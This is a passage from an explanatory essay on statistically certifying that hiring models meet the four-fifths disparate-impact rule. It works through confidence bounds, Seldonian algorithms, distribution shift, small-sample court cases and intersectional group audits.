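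4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns the message "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the test on held-out data. It would still hold if the search for a candidate ignored the constraint, but the algorithm would return a model less often.

An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee, so it matters how often a Seldonian algorithm finds a solution. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same research group, it may fail to find one because the user asked for something impossible or supplied too little data. The message does not indicate which reason applies.

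Thomas and colleagues recommend the method mainly where the user can fall back on an existing decision process. That advice suits their insulin-dosing study, where a patient can stay on the current treatment. In hiring, the existing screen may be the cause of the disparity, and nobody has certified it. Returning "No Solution Found" keeps an uncertain model out of use, but it does not protect applicants from whatever the employer uses instead.

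### The upper bound

Pair each of $m$ men in the held-out data with one woman. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the man in pair $i$ passes and 0 if he fails, and let $B_i$ be the same for the woman. Each pair then supplies a number

$$Z_i = 0.8A_i - B_i ,$$

which lies between $-1$ and $0.8$, a range of 1.8. The average of these numbers, $\bar Z$, is an estimate of $g$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of independent observations falls far below its true value. For observations with a range of $b$,

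$$\Pr\left(g - \bar Z \ge t\right) \le e^{-2mt^2/b^2} .$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin of error, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$g \;\le\; \bar Z + 1.8\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

If a candidate violates the constraint, its true $g$ is above zero. The algorithm can return it only if the bound is zero or less, in which case the bound is wrong. That happens with probability at most $\delta$.

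Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the range, including the least favourable one, so its margin is wide. Thomas and colleagues therefore also use a bound based on Student's t-test:

$$g \;\lesssim\; \bar Z + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} .$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the $Z_i$ in the sample, and $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is a multiplier from a standard table, about 1.65 for a large sample and $\delta = 0.05$. This bound is exact only if $\bar Z$ follows a normal curve, which is approximately true of large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

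Suppose the delivery company holds back data on 800 men and 800 women, and the candidate model passes 400 of the men and 360 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.90 and $\bar Z$ is $-0.05$.

| Method | Margin of error | Upper bound on $g$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, in pairs | 0.078 | 0.028 | No Solution Found |
| Hoeffding, groups kept separate | 0.055 | 0.005 | No Solution Found |
| t-based, in pairs | 0.037 | −0.013 | Returns the model |

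The middle row uses a more general form of Hoeffding's inequality, which does not require pairs. Its margin is

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.64}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}} ,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the two groups. It is narrower here, and it also avoids throwing away people from the larger group who have no partner. Even so, only the approximate method returns a model whose observed ratio is well above 0.8.

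The approximation can fail badly in tiny samples. A screen that truly passes 90 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women violates the rule, but with only three pairs in the held-out data, there is a 16 per cent chance that all six people pass. Every $Z_i$ is then $-0.2$, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the t-based method certifies the screen with no margin of error. A 5 per cent guarantee from this method is therefore a reasonable estimate with large samples but unreliable with very small ones.

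### Several groups and several attempts

The four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. If there are five groups and any of them could have the highest rate, the algorithm has to check 20 ordered pairs. The usual precaution is to divide $\delta$ equally among the checks, so that each is allowed a 0.25 per cent chance of error and the total stays within 5 per cent. Thomas and colleagues do this for a constraint with two sides, giving each side $\delta/2$. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 multiplies Hoeffding's margin by about 1.4. In the example above, it raises the t-based margin from 0.037 to 0.064, and the algorithm no longer returns the model.

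This division is more cautious than the guarantee requires. If a candidate violates any of the 20 conditions, the algorithm can return it only if the bound for that condition is wrong. The probability of that is at most 5 per cent, even when every check uses the full 5 per cent. A developer does, however, need to divide $\delta$ to publish all 20 bounds with 95 per cent confidence that every one is right.

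The division is also necessary when the developer tests several models on the same held-out people. If 20 violating models each have a 5 per cent chance of passing and their results are independent, at least one will pass 64 per cent of the time. For the insulin problem, Thomas and colleagues tested a short list of $l$ candidates on one set of data and allowed each an error probability of $\delta/l$.

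A developer can lose the guarantee in the same way without meaning to. This happens if the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer drops a feature and tries again with the same held-out people. After five attempts, the probability of receiving a model that violates the constraint may be as high as 25 per cent, even if the developer learned only that each attempt failed. If the developer also looked at which women the model rejected and adjusted it to accept them, the held-out data were used to fit the model and the calculation no longer applies.

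Sequential methods account in advance for repeated testing. A developer could allot an error probability of 2.5 per cent to the first attempt, 1.25 per cent to the second, and half the previous share to each later one, so the total would never exceed 5 per cent. Another option is a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at every sample size at once. An employer could use one to check a model after each new batch of applicants and stop at any point. Both methods have wider margins than a single test on the same data.

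### The reversed burden of proof

A plaintiff's significance test and a developer's certificate can use the same selection rates, but they start from opposite presumptions.

| | Plaintiff's test | Developer's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Equal selection rates | A violation of the constraint |
| Error held to 5 per cent | Finding a disparity where there is none | Returning a model that violates the constraint |
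| Usual result with little data | No significant disparity | No Solution Found |

So a "not significant" result is never enough to certify a model. If the delivery company had held back only 100 men and 100 women and passed 50 of the men and 45 of the women, the gap would be 0.7 standard deviations, far short of the 1.96 that courts usually look for. But those figures are compatible with both equal selection rates and a gap of 18 points, which would put the ratio below 0.7. The t-based upper bound on $g$ is $+0.056$, so the developer cannot certify the model either. Since neither side can prove its case, the party with the burden of proof loses.

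With 800 men and 800 women at the same rates, the developer can certify a ratio of at least 0.8 even though the 5-point gap is now 2.00 standard deviations by the z-test, just enough for statistical significance. A woman the model rejected could take the developer's own figures to a court in Boston, where a significant gap of any size supports a prima facie case. The certificate would still be correct, but she would not need to show a ratio below 0.8.

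Using the courts' significance test as a constraint gives developers an incentive to test on fewer people. The reversal removes that incentive, because under the confidence guarantee a smaller test widens the margin and makes a model less likely to pass. Thomas and colleagues briefly consider a weaker standard for developers with little data, which requires only that nobody else could use those data to show a violation with high confidence. This standard is in effect the plaintiff's test, and it can always produce a model, but they reject it because it does not give satisfying guarantees.

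There are good reasons to presume a violation until the developer proves otherwise. The developer has the data and can act before anyone loses a job, whereas an applicant usually sees neither the model nor the other applicants. These reasons are weaker if the alternative to an uncertified model is a manager's uncertified judgment, because the presumption then applies only to the model.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare a cheaper or safer drug with an established one. If 40 of 50 patients recover on the old drug and 38 of 50 on the new one, the difference is not significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12 points in the new drug's favour to 20 points against it, which is hardly evidence that the drugs are equally good. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers presume that the new drug is worse by more than a margin they chose beforehand, and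 they need enough evidence to reject that presumption. With a margin of 10 points, this trial would fail because the interval includes differences of up to 20 points against the new drug.

US regulators apply a two-sided version to generic drugs. The manufacturer must show that average absorption is between 80 and 125 per cent of the original drug's, using a one-sided test at the full 5 per cent level for each limit. These limits happen to match the four-fifths rule applied in both directions. But researchers running a non-inferiority trial have to justify their margin by how much loss of benefit would be acceptable for patients, while the four-fifths rule uses 0.8 for every job.

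### Experiments on students' grades

Thomas and colleagues first tried their algorithms on invented job applicants. Each had a true aptitude and a résumé score equal to that aptitude plus random noise. Aptitude averaged 1 in group A and $-1$ in group B. Because the résumé scores were noisy, the most accurate line predicted each applicant's aptitude to be two-thirds of their score. It underestimated group A by a third of a point on average and overestimated group B by the same amount, a difference of 0.67. More data would not have reduced this difference, since it came from minimising error and not from chance.

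They then required the difference in average error to be at most 0.1, with $\delta = 0.05$, and ran 2,000 trials. The algorithm that used Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed about 500,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of trials. The t-based algorithm needed only about 1,500, and its rate of violations stayed below 5 per cent. A third method, which only added a penalty for unequal errors, always returned a line but often broke the limit when data were scarce.

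In the same preprint, Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades in their first three semesters from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. With a limit of 0.05, the t-based algorithm reduced the difference to 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. A penalty reduced the difference to 0.04 when it was strong enough, but only to 0.26 when it was ten times weaker. With the Seldonian algorithm, the user does not have to guess the right strength.

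The algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs of this experiment. Each run left out one student and used all the rest, so any two runs had nearly identical data. The runs show that the algorithm works on this data set, but they are not 43,303 independent tests of a 5 per cent guarantee.

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues predicted whether each student's grade average would be above 3.0, a task closer to a hiring decision. They tested five definitions of fairness separately, across 250 trials with varying amounts of data. One definition, disparate impact, required the rate of positive predictions for each sex to be at least 0.8 times the rate for the other. The Seldonian algorithms kept violations within the 5 per cent limit under all five definitions. Microsoft's Fairlearn and the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues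 each produced unfair models under at least one definition.

The group later repeated the experiment with its own software and a newer version of Fairlearn, as Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* describes. Fairlearn was almost as accurate as possible with nearly any amount of data, but it violated the 0.8 ratio with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a model and never violated the constraint, but it had only 50 trials at each sample size. At the confidence level the method itself requires, 50 trials without a violation give an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate, which is slightly too high to certify a limit of 5 per cent.

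Fairlearn does not test its models on held-out data or promise that they will comply on new data, so its violations show only that fitting a model to a constraint is different from certifying that it complies. A developer could obtain the same guarantee by adding a held-out test to a Fairlearn model.

### Effects that appear later

A screen can pass men and women at equal rates and still leave the women worse off, for example if it sends them to jobs that they soon lose. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, extend the guarantee to such outcomes. If $I$ is a later outcome, such as earnings after two years, the constraint for one group is

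$$g = \tau - \mathbb{E}[\,I \mid \text{group}\,] \le 0 ,$$

where $\tau$ is usually the group's average outcome under the model already in use.

The data contain outcomes only under the old model, so Weber and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to the decisions that the new model would make more often. Suppose the old model advanced a certain kind of applicant half the time, and the new one would advance them 80 per cent of the time. Those the old model advanced get a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and those it rejected get a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. If the advanced applicants earned \$40,000 on average and the rejected ones \$30,000, the weighted average is \$38,000, which is what the new model would produce.

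This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision that the new one might make. An employer with a strict cutoff always rejected people below it, so it has no data on what would have happened if they had advanced. Many hiring tools would fail this requirement unless the employer had advanced some applicants at random.

Weber and colleagues tested the method on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model predicted who would find full-time work, and the constraints required average outcomes for both Black and white people to be no worse than under the existing model, each with $\delta = 0.1$. In the main experiment, their algorithm never returned a model that violated the constraints in 500 trials. It returned no model with fewer than 1,000 people, and returned one 91 per cent of the time with 4,096. With 1,000 people its accuracy was 83 per cent,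 while the other methods exceeded 90 per cent. Existing methods that equalised selection or error rates violated the constraint for Black people in every trial.

These results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how the method would work in foster care. Weber and colleagues generated the later outcomes with a formula based mostly on the prediction itself, and the competing methods were not designed for those outcomes. When they reduced the prediction's influence on the outcomes, the algorithm found a solution less often. The guarantee also assumes that the world has not changed since the data were collected, and data on two-year outcomes are at least two years old.

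### Changes after certification

A guarantee about one population can fail in another. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts income from US state data for 2014. The model can become less accurate and less equal when applied to data from 2018.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a family of algorithms that assume the proportions of different kinds of people change while the people within each kind stay the same. The user must supply either the new proportions or a range for each. Shifty then reweights the held-out data to match the new population before it calculates the bound.

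The earlier model selects 70 per cent of people with dispatching experience and 30 per cent of those without. In the developer's data, half of each sex has experience, so $g$ is $-0.10$ and the algorithm would certify the model given a large enough sample. In the company's city, 60 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants have experience. Experienced women therefore get a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and inexperienced women a weight of 1.6. With the new weights, the estimated selection rate falls from 50 to 38 per cent for women and rises from 50 to 54 per cent for men. This raises $g$ to $+0.05$, and the algorithm would probably withhold the model.

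If the developer knows only that between 20 and 50 per cent of female applicants will have experience, the algorithm uses the least favourable proportion in that range. A wide range gives more protection but makes "No Solution Found" more likely.

In tests on census data and the Brazilian students, Giguere and colleagues found that earlier methods sometimes violated their constraints after a shift and that Shifty did not. Shifty rarely failed to return a model and lost no accuracy when it had enough data. However, they created the shifts by resampling, so every shift satisfied their assumptions. The experiments therefore show that Shifty handles the kind of shift it was designed for. An employer would still have to show that its own applicants differ from the training data only in that way.

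*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers a different change, where the share of each group that would do the job well shifts. A model might pass 80 per cent of good dispatchers and 30 per cent of poor ones, whatever their sex. If half the men and half the women who apply would be good, it passes 55 per cent of each. If the share among women then falls to 20 per cent, it passes 40 per cent of them, and the ratio of women's pass rate to men's drops from 1 to 0.73, although the model's error rates have not changed. The paper proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no useful model can have equal selection rates both before and after such a change. It also gives a method for estimating the new shares from applicants' features, without waiting to see how they perform, and then resetting the cutoffs.

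A vendor also may not know how customers will use its product. A certificate for a cutoff of 0.6 does not cover an employer who moves the cutoff to 0.7. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) addresses this by certifying a transformed set of features instead of a model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any yes-or-no model built on those features will have a gap in selection rates of at most $\varepsilon$. To check this, the algorithm must find the most unequal model the features allow, or bound its gap, which is harder than testing a single candidate. Because the guarantee limits the gap between selection rates and not their ratio, a very selective employer's ratio could still fall below 0.8.

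Seldonian ML also lists work on corrupted training data and on machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. Such a proof removes doubt about the mathematics, but not about whether an employer's data satisfy the assumptions.

### Wrong labels and wrong constraints

The upper bound assumes that each person's recorded group is correct. If the records are wrong at random, the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a model selects 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.76. The developer has data on equal numbers of men and women but guessed their sex from their names and got 20 per cent wrong in both groups. Because each recorded group then includes people of the other sex, the selection rate is 47.6 per cent for those recorded as men and 40.4 per cent for those recorded as women, an apparent ratio of 0.85. With more data, the algorithm would be more likely to certify this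 model, even though it violates the rule.

Many of the pymetrics records were missing group labels. A bound calculated from the remaining applicants covers only people who report their group, and the model may treat the others differently. Counting one person's repeated applications as if they came from different people would make the margin too narrow.

A guarantee can also cover the wrong condition, as the invented job applicants show. The ordinary line predicted average aptitudes of 0.67 for group A and $-0.67$ for group B, a gap of 1.33. Removing the difference in average errors requires predictions that match the true averages, which are 2 points apart. A developer who certified equal average errors would widen the gap in scores, and at most cutoffs the impact ratio would fall. Thomas and colleagues note that no line can keep both gaps small, so an algorithm required to do both should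 return "No Solution Found".

The student experiments also used "disparate impact" to mean the 0.8 ratio, a shorthand that Watkins and colleagues reject. A high confidence level makes the mistake harder to notice, because a certificate that a model "avoids disparate impact with 95 per cent probability" sounds like a legal conclusion, although it covers only two selection rates in one population.

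Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent harms the user never considered. The user has to name every group in advance. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. The ratio of pass rates is exactly 1 by sex and exactly 1 by race, but white women and Black men pass at only two-thirds the rate of the other two groups. The user could add constraints for all four groups, but each constraint would then be based on data from half as many people.

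## Small groups

Many employers have too few applicants to certify a model even when the only groups compared are men and women. A developer can calculate in advance how many applicants certification would require.

### The sample a certificate requires

Suppose the delivery company's model has a true selection rate of 30 per cent for both men and women. The developer, who does not know this, wants to certify with 95 per cent confidence that the impact ratio is at least 0.8. The developer also wants the attempt to have an 80 per cent chance of success, known as its power.

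In the linear form of the four-fifths rule, $g = 0.8 \times 0.30 - 0.30 = -0.06$, so the model complies with 6 points to spare. With $n$ applicants of each sex, the standard deviation of the estimate of $g$ is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.70}{n}} = \frac{0.587}{\sqrt n} .$$

The upper bound falls to zero only if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard deviations below zero. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true value has to be another 0.842 standard deviations lower. So

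$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times 0.587}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 590 .$$

The developer needs about 590 men and 590 women to certify a model that treats them identically. Lower selection rates reduce the standard deviation, but they reduce the room for error faster. If the model selects 10 per cent of each sex, $g$ is only $-0.02$, and

$$n = \left(\frac{2.487 \times 0.384}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}300 .$$

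Both figures assume that the true rates for men and women are equal. If the true rates are 30 per cent for men and 27 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.90, the developer again needs about 2,300 of each. Adding more men reduces the number of women needed, but if both true rates are 30 per cent, the developer would need about 360 women even with an unlimited number of men.

These calculations use the normal approximation. A developer who wants a guarantee without it can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each rate separately, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The margins then add up to

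$$1.8\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} ,$$

which shrinks to 0.06 when $n$ is about 1,660. At that size the estimate will clear the margin only about half the time, and an 80 per cent chance takes about 2,400 applicants per group. A single Hoeffding bound on both groups together is tighter and needs about 680 and 1,180. But Hoeffding margins do not narrow as selection rates fall, so at rates of 10 per cent the figure of 1,660 becomes about 15,000.

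### The same few applicants under each method

The table gives each method's chance of an unwelcome result for a fair model and an unfair one. The fair model selects 30 per cent of both men and women. The unfair model selects 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, so the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60. The significance test is a two-tailed z-test at the 5 per cent level, and the certificate uses the normal approximation.

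| Applicants of each sex | Fair model fails the raw four-fifths rule | Unfair model passes the significance test | Fair model fails to get a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 86% | 89% |
| 100 | 30% | 49% | 73% |
| 590 | 1% | under 1% | 20% |

With 20 applicants of each sex, 95 per cent of fair models and 86 per cent of unfair ones pass the significance test, so passing is very weak evidence that a model is fair. Only 11 per cent of fair models receive the certificate, or about 1 per cent if the developer uses the Hoeffding bound. The raw ratio looks decisive at any sample size, but with groups this small most fair models fail it, half of them because men happened to do worse.

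For a small employer, therefore, nearly every model passes the test, almost none can be certified under the guarantee, and the ratio flags some fair processes by chance.

### Error rates of the four-fifths rule

The EEOC put the four-fifths rule into the Uniform Guidelines without formally analyzing or simulating how it would behave, according to Roth, Bobko and Switzer's *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (2006). A year after the Guidelines, Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (*Management Science*, 1979) calculated the rule's error rates for two and three groups across a range of true pass rates. It found that in many situations the rule would flag fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time and would also miss many cases of real discrimination.

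A companion article, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979), gives exact error probabilities for an employer that selects a predetermined number of people. Fixing the number can make the rule impossible to satisfy. If equal numbers of men and women apply for five jobs, the most even split is three to two, a ratio of 0.67, so the employer fails the rule no matter whom it hires. Nine is the smallest odd number of jobs with which the employer can pass, by hiring five of one sex and four of the other.

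Roth and colleagues simulated employers that used two consecutive selection stages, with no true difference between majority and minority applicants. With 200 applicants, 12 per cent of them from the minority, the four-fifths rule gave false alarms between 10 and 35 per cent of the time when employers were selective. A simpler case shows why. Suppose an employer picks 20 of 200 applicants at random, and 24 of the applicants belong to the minority. On average it will pick 2.4 minority applicants, but 27 per cent of the time it will pick fewer than two and fail the rule.

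Also requiring a statistically significant result eliminated many of the false alarms in the simulations. But with 24 people in the smaller group, many real disparities would also fail the significance test.

### Courts and small samples

Roger Fudge, who is Black, applied to the fire academy in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1974. He ranked sixth of 248 applicants on schooling and military service but fell to 195th after the written exam, and the academy turned him down. The First Circuit's *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985) gives the academy's admissions for 1972 through 1974.

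| Year | Black applicants admitted | White applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 0 of 9 | 20 of 75 |
| 1973 | 1 of 20 | 40 of 179 |
| 1974 | 1 of 24 | 29 of 224 |

The impact ratio in 1974 was 0.32, and the trial judge found a disparate impact. The First Circuit agreed that the gap looked substantial but reversed, holding that a plaintiff who relies entirely on such a small sample must show that chance is an unlikely explanation. Judge Breyer added that a fair exam would admit one Black applicant or none 18 per cent of the time.

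The trial judge had also relied on the earlier years, and combining them with 1974 would have changed the result. The shortfall of Black admissions is about 1.3 standard deviations for 1974 alone, and about 2.8 for all three years under the Mantel–Haenszel test, which does not merge the pools. The First Circuit refused to combine the years because the exam had changed. General knowledge questions had carried about a quarter of the points in 1972 and 1973 but were absent from the 1974 exam.

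That reasoning is sound, because a new exam may have a different impact, but it leaves applicants unprotected when an employer keeps changing its test. The judges recognised in a footnote that an employer could do this on purpose so that its figures never accumulated, but they held that the difficulty could not justify liability without proof. A company that refits its hiring model every few months would put its applicants in the same position as Fudge.

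Other evidence can make up for a small sample. In *Boston Chapter, NAACP v. Beecher*, the First Circuit (1974) also had data on very few minority test-takers, because few had applied to be firefighters until recently. Breyer noted that the deciding evidence there was uncontested expert testimony that Black and Spanish-surnamed candidates typically did worse on that type of written test. Fudge's expert offered nothing similar. Breyer suggested that a comparison of average exam scores would also have been relevant. Scores carry more information than a count of passes, which doesn't distinguish a candidate who misses by one point from one who misses by thirty.

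In the Eighth Circuit's *Mems v. City of St. Paul* (2000), Black firefighters challenged a written exam for promotion to captain. White candidates had a higher pass rate in all four years at issue, and experts on both sides agreed that the results violated the four-fifths rule. But the experts also agreed that the relevant samples, which ranged from three to seven people, were too small for statistical significance, and the disparate impact claim failed.

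No minimum group size works for every case, because an extreme result in even a tiny group can count as evidence. If seven candidates all fail a test that half of everyone passes, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 128. According to AELE's *Law Library of Case Summaries*, the Second Circuit declined to disregard a sample of seven women who had taken a firefighters' strength test, and ruled that the test's time limit was too strict. But a moderate result in a tiny group will almost never count as evidence, so discounting small samples fails people whose group is rare at every employer they apply to, even when all of those employers use the same flawed test.

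Courts can also err against employers. Fulcrum (2013), a consultancy, objects that the plaintiffs in *Howe v. City of Akron* could rely on the four-fifths rule alone, although more rigorous methods pointed against adverse impact. In a small promotion round, that approach can make an employer liable for a disparity that arose by chance.

### Pooling and its conditions

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, section 4D in the Code of Federal Regulations lets agencies consider results over a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. In the Boston hair-test case, the plaintiffs could use eight years of results. Maatman and Riley (2014) report that the First Circuit rejected the city's argument about aggregation.

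The plaintiffs in *Mems* tried to get a larger sample by pooling minority groups instead of years, comparing all minority candidates with white candidates. The Eighth Circuit said this would suit a claim about the exam's effect on minorities in general, but the plaintiffs were complaining of its effect on African Americans. The court distinguished a Minnesota case in which the plaintiff had shown that a test affected other minorities in the same way as Hispanic candidates.

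This condition is hard to satisfy when a group is small, since showing that two groups fared alike requires data on each. Without the condition, though, pooling groups can hide disparities, much as pooling positions did in the pymetrics records. If an exam passes 60 per cent of white candidates, 60 of 100 Asian candidates and 4 of 20 Black candidates, the combined minority pass rate is 53 per cent and the impact ratio is 0.89, even though only 20 per cent of Black candidates passed.

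### Leaving small groups out

New York City lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This prevents false alarms based on a handful of people, but a group's percentage share is a poor measure of how much evidence there is about it. In a pool of 400 applicants, a group of eight meets the threshold, although almost no result for it would be reliable. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor may omit a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people to certify a model that selects every group at the same rate of 30 per cent.

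The exclusion also affects combinations of traits most. An ethnic group that makes up 3 per cent of applicants appears in the audit, but if half its members are women, the auditor can omit both its women and its men from the combined categories. An omitted group has no published ratio. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, warn that removing small groups from an analysis may further marginalise already marginalised people.

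A minimum number of people would be better than a minimum percentage. An auditor could still publish the counts for groups below the minimum so that other auditors could combine them later.

### Black women over 40

Title VII covers race and sex, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers workers aged 40 and over. A Black woman over 40 may face a disadvantage that Black men, white women and younger Black women do not share. Ordinary records may not reveal it, because the U.S. Department of Labor's published version of the Uniform Guidelines tells employers to keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups but does not list combinations of these categories.

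Five racial and ethnic groups, two sexes and two age bands make 20 combinations, and each added trait multiplies that number. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities.

Samples also shrink quickly as groups are defined by more attributes. If 12 per cent of applicants are Black, half of those are women and a third of those women are over 40, then Black women over 40 make up 2 per cent of the pool, or 40 out of 2,000 applicants. Certification requires 360 of them even with an unlimited comparison group, so the employer would need 18,000 applicants.

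Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor compares 19 groups with one reference group at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are roughly independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent among the tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard deviations. With 100 people in each group and true selection rates of 30 and 18 per cent, the chance of detecting the disparity then falls from about 51 to 15 per cent. The correction protects the employer from false alarms, but the more groups the auditor tests, the harder it becomes to detect a real disparity affecting any one of them.

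The difficulty in certifying all 20 groups is different, because all 19 comparisons have to succeed. If each has an 80 per cent chance of success and they are independent, all 19 will succeed only 1.4 per cent of the time. Raising the chance that all 19 succeed to 80 per cent would take about 1,460 applicants in each group, or 29,000 in all.

Checking only race and sex separately avoids these problems, but it can miss the worst disparities. In an extreme example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), a model accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equal in size, its selection rates are still equal by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues also found such violations when they applied standard methods to real data. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*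 (2026), reports that models from common fairness algorithms frequently meet constraints on single traits while treating combined groups unequally.

Kearns and colleagues propose a constraint on every group $S$ in a large collection:

$$\Pr(S)\,\left|SR_S - SR_{\text{all}}\right| \le \gamma .$$

Here $\Pr(S)$ is the group's share of the population and $SR_{\text{all}}$ is the overall selection rate. One algorithm, the Auditor, searches for the group with the worst violation, and another, the Learner, adjusts the model to reduce it. The two alternate until neither can improve. Kearns and colleagues prove that the Auditor's search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often do it well in practice. They used this approach on a data set about communities and crime to find models with approximately equal false positive rates across groups defined by combinations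 of 18 protected traits.

The amount of data they need grows with the number of traits rather than the much larger number of groups, because they multiply each gap by the group's share of the pool. For Black women over 40, who make up 2 per cent of the pool, a limit of $\gamma = 0.01$ permits a gap of 50 percentage points. For a group smaller than 1 per cent, the limit permits any gap.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. They say it violates "minimal justice", the principle that a standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. They add that the constraint discourages data collection. For example, with a gap of 20 points and $\gamma = 0.01$, the same model passes if the group makes up 2 per cent of the data and fails if it makes up 20 per cent.

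The objection about minimal justice is persuasive. The objection about incentives depends on how the developer measures $\Pr(S)$. In the formula, $\Pr(S)$ is the group's share of the population, so a developer who deliberately oversamples the group should still use that share, and the constraint would not tighten. But the weighting only relaxes the requirement until the available data can support it, so the shortage of data remains.

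### Exact and mid-p tests

Fisher's exact test has no minimum sample size, as DCI Consulting notes. But it assumes that the number of applicants in each group and the total number selected are fixed in advance. This assumption suits the Providence academy, which had 30 places, but not a model with a fixed cutoff, which might pass 5 applicants one month and 12 the next. Mitratech, a software company, cites research showing that personnel data rarely meet the assumption and that the test is conservative, meaning it gives fewer false positives than its nominal level allows.

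With 20 people of each sex, Fisher's test at the 5 per cent level flags a fair model with a true rate of 30 per cent for both sexes only 2.5 per cent of the time. It flags an unfair model with true rates of 30 and 18 per cent only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the z-test.

The mid-p test reduces this conservatism by counting only half the probability of the exact result observed:

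$$p_{\text{mid}} = \Pr(X < x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(X = x) .$$

In Fudge's case, the probability of no Black admissions is 0.038 and the probability of exactly one is 0.142. The one-tailed exact p-value is their sum, 0.18, and the mid-p value is 0.11, so neither is significant. The choice of test can matter in a closer case. When the local delivery company selects 33 men instead of 30, its gap narrowly misses significance on the exact test, but the two-tailed mid-p value is about 0.04. Unlike the exact test, however, the mid-p test does not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent. Both tests use the available data more carefully, but neither can compensate for a small sample.

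### Borrowing from other groups

Bayesian partial pooling does bring in more data. It treats the gaps at many positions as related, and pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average. Suppose a vendor's model has an average gap of 2 points between men and women, and true gaps typically differ from that average by 3 points. At one small employer the measured gap is 15 points, with a standard error of 12. The pooled estimate weights each figure by its precision:

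$$\frac{15/12^2 + 2/3^2}{1/12^2 + 1/3^2} \approx 2.8 .$$

At a large employer with the same gap and a standard error of 2, the estimate would be 11 points. The method is accurate on average if the employers are comparable. The Eighth Circuit demanded evidence for this assumption in *Mems*, and a statistician can check it only roughly when most of the groups are tiny.

Partial pooling leaves people at atypical employers unprotected. If the small employer's true gap is 15 points, perhaps because it uses an unusual questionnaire, partial pooling will attribute nearly all of that gap to chance. A careful analyst would let positions with known differences have different averages, but this only accounts for differences the analyst has thought of.

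### Gaps that chance inflates

Comparing many small groups exaggerates inequality even when each group's observed selection rate is an unbiased estimate. If each of the 20 combinations of race, sex and age has 40 applicants, and the model's true selection rate is 30 per cent for every group, the observed rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest will typically exceed the lowest by about 27 points, giving the least-selected group an impact ratio of roughly 0.4. The four-fifths rule makes this worse by comparing every group with the one with the highest observed rate, which is often the rate that chance has raised the most.

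Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) mistook chance variation for a substantial disparity in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They were testing whether language models scored otherwise identical profiles differently when the names suggested different races and sexes. They compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs and found a ratio of about 2.4. But the range of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance explained almost all of the ratio.

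Lum and colleagues show that several common summaries of group differences are biased upwards for this reason. They recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that sampling alone would produce. For selection rates in $K$ groups,

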